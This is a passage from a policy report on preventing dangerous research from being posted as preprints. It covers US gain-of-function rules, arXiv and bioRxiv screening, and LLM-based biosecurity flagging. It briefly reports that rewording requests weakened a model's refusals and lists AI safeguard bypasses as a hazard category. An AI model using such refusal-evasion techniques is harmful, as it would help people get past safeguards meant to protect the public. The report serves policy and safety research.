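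In May 2024 the White House merged these policies into one, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

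### What is in force in late 2026

The July 2026 policy, which includes a funding ban and independent review, replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones it had absorbed. Much of the oversight system is new or not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave federal agencies 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days, or until mid-November, to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place. Another passage in the policy, however, allows agencies 180 days for their guidance. Universities also have 180 days to create their own review entities, so a university without one can still be in compliance in early December 2026.

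The policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, the institutions that receive it and the agencies that provide it. Institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Failing to do so may harm their chances of getting federal money later, but that matters little to a company that doesn't want any. Epstein explains that the executive branch cannot regulate private research without authority from Congress, which limited its 2022 law on the subject to federally funded work. The US government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such research, and has asked a working group to look at options for privately funded projects.

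One provision addresses the problem exposed by the Boston preprint. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must now assess all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, including work it pays for itself. Once a year, it must report any non-federally funded research that meets them. The Boston team could no longer assume that its funding source determined whether the work had to be assessed. But an annual report could still reach NIH months after a preprint appeared.

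The policy does less once a manuscript exists. A project's risk plan can include telling journal publishers about the work before submission. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research in their cover letter, they must also describe their precautions and any limits their funder placed on sharing information. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which could apply to preprints as well as journal articles. However, the policy does not mention preprints or require researchers to show anyone a manuscript before uploading it.

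A funding ban can also prevent researchers from making a discovery, whereas a redacted paper still tells other scientists what the researchers found. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that it will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

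### Computational and AI work

The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, but if a researcher designs a more dangerous virus with software and then applies for federal money to make it, the policy covers the proposal.

This appears to fix part of a weakness that Epstein found in the 2024 policy. He warned that its section on pandemic pathogens covered changes to existing pathogens and the revival of extinct ones, but could miss an entirely new one, which AI design tools might eventually make possible. The 2026 policy covers a plan to build such a pathogen with federal money, but it does not stop anyone from publishing the design.

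For now, the government has chosen to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to do this, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A month before the policy came out, technology executives including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked lawmakers to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Such checks could make a published design harder to turn into a virus, even if nobody had reviewed the paper.

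A reader needs no similar physical step to carry out a published attack on software or cryptography. These policies cover only the life sciences, so they do not apply to such work, regardless of how dangerous the finding is or who funded it.

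## What does arXiv check before it posts a paper?

arXiv's moderators may be the only outsiders who look at a paper on software or cryptography before it becomes public. The site's published moderation policy does not mention dangerous content.

### From account to announcement

An author first registers an account. Anyone new to a subject area then needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who vouches that the newcomer belongs to the research community. Until January 2026, an email address at a reputable university or research institute was enough. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorser from their own field, a change meant to reduce fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). Researchers who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Some others may still qualify automatically, for example mathematicians who have an institutional email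 address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

Endorsers must have written a certain number of recent papers in the area. arXiv asks them to know the author or see the paper, and to check only that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basics of the field. They don't have to read the paper in detail or confirm that it is correct. Endorsement could put a dangerous paper in front of a specialist before submission, but arXiv does not ask endorsers to check whether a paper is dangerous, and an established AI laboratory would rarely need an endorser.

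After an author uploads a paper, arXiv's editorial staff check that it meets technical requirements, and volunteer moderators review its content and category. *Volunteer Moderators* gives their number only as "hundreds". All are experts in their subjects, and several share each category so that somebody checks the list every day. On a typical day, a moderator may screen 10 papers in about 10 minutes, whereas the NSABB spent five and a half weeks on two papers. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

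arXiv's workload is growing quickly. Its report *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) says it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. Spending one minute on each September 2026 paper would take about 670 hours. Those papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

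arXiv then announces the paper, and an automated process gives it a permanent identifier. According to *Availability of submissions*, authors cannot get that identifier in advance, and moderation may delay the announcement.

*Withdrawing an article* explains that earlier versions of a paper stay in place after a withdrawal, and that authors must give a reason, which arXiv displays publicly. An author who wrote that the method was dangerous would draw attention to a version that anyone could still download.

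arXiv considers requests to remove a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to its licence. An employer that owned the rights might be able to use this rule, but an author who simply regretted posting could not. arXiv also reserves a general right to remove any content, so it could make an exception for a dangerous paper. Its moderation policy does not explain when it would.

### No written rule on dangerous content

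The moderation policy gives many reasons for declining a paper, including careless preparation, a lack of originality, plagiarism, falsified content and an unsuitable article type. It also has a section on potentially offensive images, such as obscene or violent ones. It does not mention biosecurity, cybersecurity, dual-use research or misuse. Smith and Sandbrink noticed the same omission in 2022, and arXiv has changed its rules many times since then without addressing it.

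Despite the omission, arXiv can decline any submission at its sole discretion, and the policy describes its list of reasons as incomplete. A moderator who noticed a dangerous paper could flag it, and arXiv may handle some cases informally. But the policy contains no instruction to look for such papers, and with a minute per paper, moderators are unlikely to notice a risk that the abstract does not make obvious.

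arXiv's quality checks don't screen out dangerous research that is scientifically sound. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, credits arXiv with largely blocking or limiting misinformation about climate science, but the harmful papers in that case were also bad science. A working attack on a widely used cipher would be original, significant and of great interest to specialists, so it would easily pass arXiv's tests.

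A moderator worried about a submission would also have trouble getting advice. Moderators must treat submissions as privileged information and not share what they learn from them. The policy has no exception for consulting an outside security specialist or warning a company whose product has a flaw. A moderator could raise the matter with arXiv's staff, but the policy doesn't specify what the staff should do next.

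### Stricter rules in 2025 and 2026

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025, mostly to deal with a flood of papers that people had written with AI. In November 2025 it began rejecting most computer-science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, unless their authors could show that they had already passed peer review. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

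The new endorsement rule followed in January 2026. In February, arXiv began requiring a full English version of every paper. Previously, only the abstract had to be in English. According to Slashdot's summary of a *Nature* report, authors may use AI to translate their papers, and only about 1% of submissions were in other languages.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv wants "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the author. The ban applies to everyone listed as an author. After it ends, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept each of their new papers before they can post it on arXiv. According to Particle News, a moderator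 must document the problem and a section chair must confirm it. Authors can appeal.

On 1 July arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent non-profit. Information Today (2026) reports that arXiv's mission stayed the same and that it hoped to work more closely with governments and scientific societies and to raise more money from donors. The Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences were already paying to modernise its technology. More money could eventually pay for more careful screening, but the move did not introduce a rule on dangerous research.

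The latest change, on 1 October, limits each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors were taking up far too much of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could be delayed "for days or weeks". Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

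These changes show that arXiv has more power over authors than its light checks suggest. It can refuse a whole type of paper, require new authors to find an endorser, and ban every author of a careless manuscript for a year. It uses these powers to control the quality and volume of submissions.

Two of the rules also give journals and conferences back some of the control they lose when authors post their own papers. Computer-science reviews, and papers by anyone returning from a ban, must pass peer review before arXiv will take them. arXiv could require the same of a dangerous paper without inventing a new procedure. The benefit would depend on how well the journal assessed the risk of misuse, but an editor would at least have time to consult someone.

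### Can arXiv enforce the rules it has?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce even the ban on unchecked AI text. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with invented references were likely to appear on arXiv every year. He based this on a study, co-written by arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 such references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, he argued, authors would have little reason to change.

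Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more hopeful. She saw the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, and said research had plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them. Even occasional bans might deter a business that depends on posting many papers.

The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit on submissions applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large team can take turns. October, the first month of the limit, had a record total. However, October has one more day than September, and the average number of papers per day rose by only about 1%. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell.

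Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit itself. She argues that arXiv now restricts how much science it accepts to fit the time its volunteers have, even though researchers using AI can legitimately produce results much faster than before. Rejected papers also count towards the monthly total. She acknowledges the pressure on moderators, noting that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

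To apply a rule on dangerous papers, arXiv would have to judge whether a method would help an attacker. That takes expertise and often leaves room for argument, whereas anyone can look up a reference and find that it does not exist. Dangerous papers are probably far rarer than careless ones, so arXiv would have fewer cases to decide, but most of the work would be finding them among more than 40,000 submissions a month.

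A moderator's mistake would also be harder to remedy if the paper contained a dangerous method rather than an invented reference. After a paper with an invented reference is posted, arXiv can still ban the authors and readers can ignore the paper, but a ban would leave a dangerous method available.

### What bioRxiv and medRxiv do differently

bioRxiv and medRxiv have a written procedure for potentially harmful papers. The non-profit openRxiv runs both servers, and they share a two-stage check. Staff first look at the scope, type and completeness of the manuscript. According to bioRxiv (2022), volunteer scientists who lead their own research groups then ask whether it is biological research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. If they are concerned, they flag it for discussion by staff, who can bring in the server's founders or outside advisers. arXiv's public rules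 describe no similar route to outside advice.

The servers can return a manuscript for the authors to address the problem, or decline it as better suited to publication after peer review. bioRxiv turned away about 5% of submissions in 2022, but that figure covers all reasons and does not show how many submissions were dangerous.

| Server | Who checks the paper | Usual time | What can happen to a worrying paper | Removal after posting |
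|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Staff and volunteer subject experts | Varies, with some delays of days or weeks | arXiv can decline it, but has no published procedure for dangerous research | Only if the submitter could not legally grant the licence, apart from a general right to remove content |
| bioRxiv | Staff and volunteer scientists, with specialists for possible DURC | 24–48 hours | Staff discuss it, then may return or decline it | Only in extraordinary circumstances |
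| medRxiv | Staff and volunteer health professionals, with specialists for possible DURC | 2–4 days | Staff discuss it, then may return or decline it | Extremely rare, for legal or safety reasons |

In 2022 bioRxiv's example of a harmful paper was one that might mislead or frighten the public, such as a study disputing the link between tobacco and cancer. Its parent organisation, openRxiv, was more explicit about misuse in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (October 2026). There it explains that dedicated experts screen possible dual-use research of concern, as well as research done entirely on a computer if it could pose a biosecurity risk. A paper on an AI model that designs viral proteins could therefore get a specialist review at bioRxiv that arXiv does not promise.

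This screening does not stop every paper that later alarms people. bioRxiv posted the Boston University coronavirus preprint in October 2022, four months after publishing its account of the two-stage check. The screeners may have missed the risk, or considered it and judged the paper safe to post.

medRxiv (2022) describes further checks for ethical approval, clinical-trial registration and details that could identify patients. The server's concern with dangerous content also affects which languages it accepts. medRxiv explains in its answers to authors' questions that it takes papers only in English because it cannot screen for dangerous material in other languages. It asks for supplementary files, where authors often put detailed methods, in formats that its screeners can easily open.

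medRxiv already makes authors redact their preprints to protect patients. If a combination of details could identify someone, the authors must take those details out and tell readers to contact them for access. If they cannot remove the sensitive material, medRxiv directs them to a journal. The same arrangement could work for a dangerous method, at least when the rest of the paper is useful without it. But recognising a patient's exact age or photograph is much easier than working out which line of a method an attacker needs. Authors would also have to decide for themselves which requests to trust, a problem that the US government failed to solve for the H5N1 papers.

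Neither bioRxiv nor medRxiv will hold a paper until a date the authors choose. In coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell the people who can fix a weakness and publish after an agreed delay, so they would have to wait out that delay before submitting to either server.

These checks would be hard for arXiv to copy. openRxiv reports that its servers have not yet faced the surge in submissions seen elsewhere, and it can recruit screeners who know biology or medicine. arXiv would need people who could judge misuse in cryptography, software security, AI and several other fields. It could start with a few categories, or use software to pick out papers for experts to read. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried the software approach on bioRxiv preprints in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*.

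SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, also checks papers before posting them. Its *Moderation Policy* leaves full legal, ethical and scientific responsibility with the authors. The policy bans people who waste moderators' time with fraudulent papers or AI-produced papers that lack original content. Like arXiv's recent rules, these bans protect volunteers from bad submissions.

### Where a refused paper can go

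If one server refuses a paper, its author can submit it to another. At least one paper that bioRxiv declined later appeared on arXiv. medRxiv refuses manuscripts already on other servers, but that does not stop an author from going elsewhere after a refusal. Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* describes a proposal by Smith and Sandbrink that servers share their concerns about a paper and hold it back until after peer review.

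Even if all the main servers agreed to refuse a paper, its authors could still post it on their own websites, as arXiv points out to people who cannot get an endorsement. After bioRxiv declined a study of natural selection in humans as "not within scope", *bioRxiv wouldn't host our paper on natural selection, why not?* gave the authors' account online. Authors could also use a general-purpose research repository such as Zenodo. In April 2026 an independent researcher who had failed to persuade arXiv to relax its endorsement rule posted an *Open Letter* (2026) about the dispute there. Neither case involved dangerous research, but an author could publish a dangerous method in the same way.

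Losing access to arXiv does matter to some authors, because in computer science and AI, Richardson notes, having a complete paper there can itself bring status. A student or academic who needs that recognition might agree to leave out a method if arXiv made that a condition of posting. An anonymous author who only wanted the method to circulate would have little reason to agree. A large AI company can attract readers wherever it publishes, and Anthropic used the code-hosting site GitHub for its papers on lattice cryptography.

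## Could screening software find the dangerous papers?

Software could scan every submission to a preprint server and pass a small share to experts. This would help moderators, who have little time for each paper. In May 2026 Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on bioRxiv preprints, in what they describe as the first systematic study of its kind. Their software found many papers on sensitive topics, but the study can't show how many of those were dangerous or how many dangerous papers the software missed.

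### How the bioRxiv test worked

The team collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. A word filter kept the 2,361 (4.5%) that mentioned a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical weapon, or certain technical and policy terms. Most of the words came from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons materials. The filter was deliberately broad. Its list included SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, so it could keep an ordinary COVID-19 or flu paper.

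OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then scored the newest 1,000 of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria followed the DURC categories in US policy, such as making a pathogen deadlier or harder to treat. Three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The team devised the other five to detect practical detail, such as how to produce or acquire a dangerous agent. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The software flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3, meaning moderate evidence.

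It flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a practical-detail criterion. Some papers were in more than one of these groups, and 13 were in all three.

If the model had flagged the remaining 1,361 papers at the same rate, it would have flagged about 550 of the original 52,713, or roughly 1%. That is 23 papers a month, which bioRxiv's DURC specialists could probably review.

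### What a flag is worth

A flag shows only that a paper's abstract touches on a sensitive subject. Sharma and colleagues are careful not to claim that a flagged paper would help anyone cause harm. Their instructions to the model included a worked example about a study comparing how well different H5N1 strains spread between hamsters. The study scored 3 for enhancing a pathogen, enough for a flag, on the grounds that differences between strains implied a potential to adapt.

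The software also flagged a study of how a bat coronavirus infects cells and evades the immune system. The team acknowledged that the study served a legitimate public health goal. The journal *PLOS Pathogens* published it, and its editors evidently saw no reason to hold it back.

The model read only titles and abstracts, but the details that matter for redaction are usually in the methods, supplementary files or code. If the H5N1 papers had appeared with their conclusions but without their methods, as the NSABB first asked, their abstracts might have changed very little. The model would probably have given the redacted and full versions similar scores.

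The team measured the model's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between repeated runs with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alphas on the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, so none reached the higher standard. Eight reached the lower one after rounding.

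Alpha was lowest for routes to making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and details relevant to turning it into a weapon (0.40), which are among the details a reviewer would most want to find. The low values may be partly statistical, because a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply when nearly every score is zero. The paper also names some criteria inconsistently. Its fourth DURC criterion is "altered host range" in the definitions but "enhanced transmissibility" in the table of alphas, so it is unclear what some of the better results measure.

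Even perfectly consistent scores could be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake three times. To check the scores, experts would have to judge a large sample of the papers without first seeing how the model scored them. The team had not done this and lists it as future work.

A second model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19 across all the criteria, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.16. A server that changed models but kept the same threshold could therefore flag far fewer papers, or far more. Both models are old by late 2026 standards. A newer one might do better, but it would need the same expert check.

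The team also scored two sets of papers that they expected to be harmless. One set, a random sample of 500 bioRxiv papers that the word filter had rejected, averaged 0.02. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was too small to show that the filter misses few dangerous papers. If 50 of the roughly 50,000 rejected papers had been dangerous, a random sample of 500 would have included only 0.5 of them on average.

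The other set was 500 random arXiv papers, which averaged 0.001. All the criteria concerned biological or similar agents, so an abstract announcing a practical attack on the encryption used by banks would also have scored about zero. The result confirms that most arXiv papers are not about dangerous pathogens, but it provides no evidence about AI hazards.

### What human reviewers have found

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has screened manuscripts with both software and human review for years. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the system at ASM's 16 journals, which include the *Journal of Virology*. Software searches manuscripts for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a US government list. People also check each manuscript against a set of questions. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and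 sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

The journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although they had published some with an editorial. This could mean that the screen works well but few dangerous papers are submitted, or equally that reviewers nearly always favour publication. Either way, better detection alone would not necessarily have led to more redactions.

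Most journals have less experience. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues at a US environmental health institute. Of the 155 life-science journals that responded, only 7.7% had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8%, or about nine, had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. The true number may have been higher, because one editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

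Journals do occasionally reject papers over biosecurity concerns. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief in which none had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. But Nightingale recalls an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two. One described a way to defeat the usual tests for smallpox virus, and the other modelled airborne anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction and later published it elsewhere.

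Developers could test screening software against these decisions if enough of them were on record. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023), in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, studied eight organisations that manage biological risk, including ASM and the journal *Science*, and interviewed people at 12 others. All eight relied on qualitative judgement. Those that reviewed projects in depth used informal discussions, which they found hard to describe or standardise. Organisations also rarely documented their practices formally. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* similarly notes that little became public about how earlier reviews worked in practice. A developer would therefore probably have to pay experts to judge a new set of papers.

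### Rare papers and false alarms

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. In an invented example, a server receives 30,000 papers in a month, three of them dangerous. The software detects 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

On average it would flag 2.7 dangerous papers (3 × 0.9) and about 300 harmless ones (29,997 × 0.01). Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, so reviewers would read about 112 flagged papers for each dangerous one they received. Perfect detection would barely help, as it would add only 0.3 of a paper a month. Cutting the false-alarm rate would help much more:

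| Harmless papers wrongly flagged | False flags a month | Dangerous papers flagged | Papers reviewed per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2.7 | 112 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would make the job easy, but proving that a system had achieved it would be hard. Developers would expect only three false alarms in a test on 30,000 harmless papers, and experts would first have to establish that the papers were harmless.

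ASM has successfully used software to find image problems, which are much more common. Over 12 months, it ran an image-checking program on 2,627 accepted manuscripts and found concerns in 410, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. If 410 of those papers were faulty, a program with the same invented error rates would flag about 369 of them correctly and 22 others falsely, so most flagged papers would have a real problem.

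Reviewing the 300 false flags in the first example at half an hour each would take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time job. At arXiv's current volume, the same error rate would produce about 400 false flags a month. Many flags might take only minutes to dismiss, but the papers that mattered most could take weeks, as Anthropic's attack on AES did.

The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they recognised 80% of the dangerous papers the software sent them and held back 5% of the harmless ones, they would stop about two dangerous papers a month and delay 15 harmless ones. These error rates are invented too, but they are not especially high for a job that depends so much on judgement.

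Finding reviewers would also be difficult. Among the organisations Greene and colleagues studied, most of those that used outside reviewers relied on volunteers, often people the organisation already knew. iGEM, which runs an international competition in engineering biology, pays its outside safety reviewers because they must assess hundreds of projects in a short time. arXiv would face a similar workload every month, across many more subjects. Even bioRxiv, which mainly needs expertise in biology, said it had been unsure how broad its reviewers' expertise should be.

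### What could go on a list for AI?

A list of pathogens gives software definite terms to search for. The list changes slowly, and authors normally name the organism they studied. But such lists still miss dangers. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained in 2023 that "lists are static" and encourage people to tick boxes without considering why and how someone is doing the research. *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* favours judging each project's risk. The society's journals nevertheless use a list for their first check, which is sensible if people make the later decisions.

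AI findings have no equivalent set of names. A language model's name may be out of date within months, and it appears in thousands of harmless papers. Cipher names are little better, because researchers publish attacks on AES partly to show how secure it remains, and most of these attacks work only on shortened versions. A list of widely used systems would also have missed Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a scheme not yet in use.

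A paper's danger also depends on facts that change after the authors finish writing. An attack on a program matters less once its users have installed a fix. Security papers that help defenders also share much of their vocabulary with papers that help attackers, because researchers often have to demonstrate an attack before anyone can defend against it. A word filter for AI papers would therefore probably have a higher false-alarm rate than one for pathogen papers.

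Denmark has a partial solution in biology. According to Greene and colleagues, its biosecurity agency uses lists of agents and equipment but also regulates any technology that could strongly help someone develop a biological weapon. A list for AI could similarly describe outcomes. It might start with entries like these:

| Possible entry | What software could look for | What an expert would need to find out |
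|---|---|---|
| A practical attack on widely used software or encryption | A named product or standard, with a working demonstration or a large fall in cost | Whether the attack works, and whether the people who can fix the flaw know about it |
| A general way around AI models' safeguards | High success rates against several current models | Whether it still works, and whether developers can block it |
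| An AI agent that attacks computer systems with little human help | Tests on real systems and a link to code | Whether the code would help people who could not build the agent themselves |
| A model that can design dangerous biological agents | Listed pathogens, or a link to the model's weights | Whether the designs would work in a laboratory |

Software would do better with full papers than with abstracts, especially for the third entry, where a link to working code may matter more than anything in the abstract. Experts would still have to answer the questions in the last column, and some of the answers would not be in the paper. A reviewer might have to ask the authors whether they had warned a company about a flaw, or ask the company.

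An author who knew the list could also avoid a flag by changing a few words. An honest author would have little reason to do so unless a flag meant a long delay. Sharma and colleagues already acknowledge that the word filter misses papers that describe the same ideas in different terms.

### Should servers share their flags?

Smith and Sandbrink proposed in 2022 that preprint servers share their flags and withhold flagged papers until after peer review, so that authors could not post them on another server instead. They thought this was feasible because there are far fewer major preprint servers than journals, and gave bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and preprints.org as examples.

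They also suggested that servers ask authors to declare that their work has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without such a declaration. This would take little effort and might make some authors think about the risk for the first time. But the rule would be too strict for computer security, where almost any useful attack paper has dual-use potential. arXiv could instead ask authors what harm the work might enable and whom they have warned.

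False alarms make flag-sharing riskier. If servers shared every flag from the software in the invented example, about 300 harmless papers a month would need peer review before any major server would post them. Authors trying to establish that they had a result first could lose months. Servers should share a flag only after a person has reviewed the paper, and authors would need a way to appeal. Even then, one reviewer's mistake would affect the author at every participating server.

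Peer review might not lead to redaction either. Few life-science journals in Resnik's survey had a dual-use policy, and ASM's journals had never redacted a paper. The main effect might be delay, which could still be useful for a software flaw if somebody used the time to fix it. But arXiv would have to relax its confidentiality rule before it could share a flag with another server or warn the affected company.

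A shared list could also help an attacker if it leaked, because it would point to the handful of papers, out of tens of thousands, that experts considered dangerous. The attacker could then look for copies elsewhere or learn from the titles which problems someone had solved. Servers could reduce the damage by sharing only the information needed to recognise a paper, and not the reasons for listing it, although a title alone can reveal a lot.

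Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others can check their work, but the release could also help an attacker find dangerous papers. However, the titles and abstracts were already public, and anyone with a language model could produce a similar list. The scores are also least consistent for practical details, so they are a poor guide to the papers an attacker would most want. A list checked by experts would be much more useful to an attacker. The team also suggests that authors tick a box on the preprint server to declare dual-use content so that others can filter for it, but an attacker could use the same filter if the labels were public.

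Shared flags could keep a refused paper off the other main servers, but not off a personal website or a smaller server. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting. They suggest that funders and universities encourage or require researchers to use servers with adequate checks, but this would not reach a company that pays for its own research.

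The scheme's success would depend largely on why the author was posting the paper. Someone who had not noticed the risk might agree to remove a method after one email from a reviewer, and nobody would need to alert other servers. But the smallpox paper's author had heard the editor's concerns and still found another publisher.

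## What do AI researchers already leave out of their papers?

AI researchers already withhold methods, test questions, datasets and whole models, usually without a journal or government asking them to. The authors or their employer decide what to leave out, and readers have to take part of the work on trust. Some of these choices take almost no effort, but one team spent at least a year and a half deciding how to publish a paper.

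### Omitted methods and delayed models

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring of a drug-design model to favour predicted toxicity, and in under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The team published the result as a warning and left out the operational detail, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-discovery methods.

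The team made that choice themselves, and it weakened the paper very little, because showing how easily someone could turn such a model to harm did not depend on any particular molecule. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so even a reader with the full list would not have known how toxic they really were. But a specialist who read the warning still learned that the approach worked and roughly how, since the review describes the main idea as little more than a change of sign.

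OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-2 in 2019, putting out four sizes of the model over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. The sizes ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

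Before OpenAI released the two largest versions of the model, it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned more about the model's benefits, partly through outside partners. These findings don't show whether the delay was worthwhile, since the danger may have been small from the start or the warning may have helped people prepare. Most outsiders could test only the sizes already released, so they could not check OpenAI's fears about the largest version until it was released.

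A staged release also fails if the model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### Private test questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, described the test in a public paper in 2025 but restricts access to the questions. Publishing them would reveal expert answers about dual-use methods. Models could also learn the answers in training, which would inflate their scores.

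SecureBio left a small amount of virology out of the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* because it judged the material too hazardous. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited anonymously. SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the matched questions. According to SecureBio, the model did better because each answer reflects agreement among several virologists, which a model trained on the whole field reproduces well but a single expert often misses.

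Some official answers might also be wrong, or some questions ambiguous. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. A virologist who could read the questions could judge how far such flaws explain the low human scores. Everyone else has to rely on the review process, which was more careful than most but which SecureBio ran itself.

Restricting access to test questions also makes it hard to compare results from different groups. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions, 172 with images and 107 without. SecureBio counts 322 questions, 221 with images and 101 without. The smaller test has more text-only questions, so it can't be the larger one with questions removed. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a revised edition, but readers without the questions can't tell whether the scores are comparable.

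An outside evaluator can partly solve this problem by running a private test the same way on many models. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week's access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filters for biological content turned off. SecureBio reported that the later version scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it. Readers still could not see the questions, but they no longer had to trust OpenAI to score its own model.

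SecureBio redacted its report sparingly. It quoted a refusal in which the model still named suitable tools for a harmful task, but replaced the tools and the task with descriptions in square brackets. Readers could see how the refusal had failed without learning which tools the model had named. SecureBio also disclosed that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, which is useful for developers to know but might also encourage someone to try it.

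Evaluators have to decide for themselves which examples are safe to print. One possible guide is BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that SecureBio's experts sorted into those an AI model should answer and those it should refuse. SecureBio designed it to help developers set refusal rules and choose training data. An evaluator could apply the same standard to a report and leave out any answer that a model should refuse to give.

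### Managed access at a biosecurity body

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI protein-design tools exposed a weakness in the safety checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. They kept the finding confidential while they worked with some of those companies on a fix, and told the wider industry in about July 2024. They posted a preprint that December, and *Science* published their paper in October 2025.

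The preprint revealed less than the journal article. Horvitz recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that peer reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details his team had withheld, whereas the outside pressure on the H5N1 papers had been to remove details. His team added a lot of information to the article and offered the most sensitive material through managed access.

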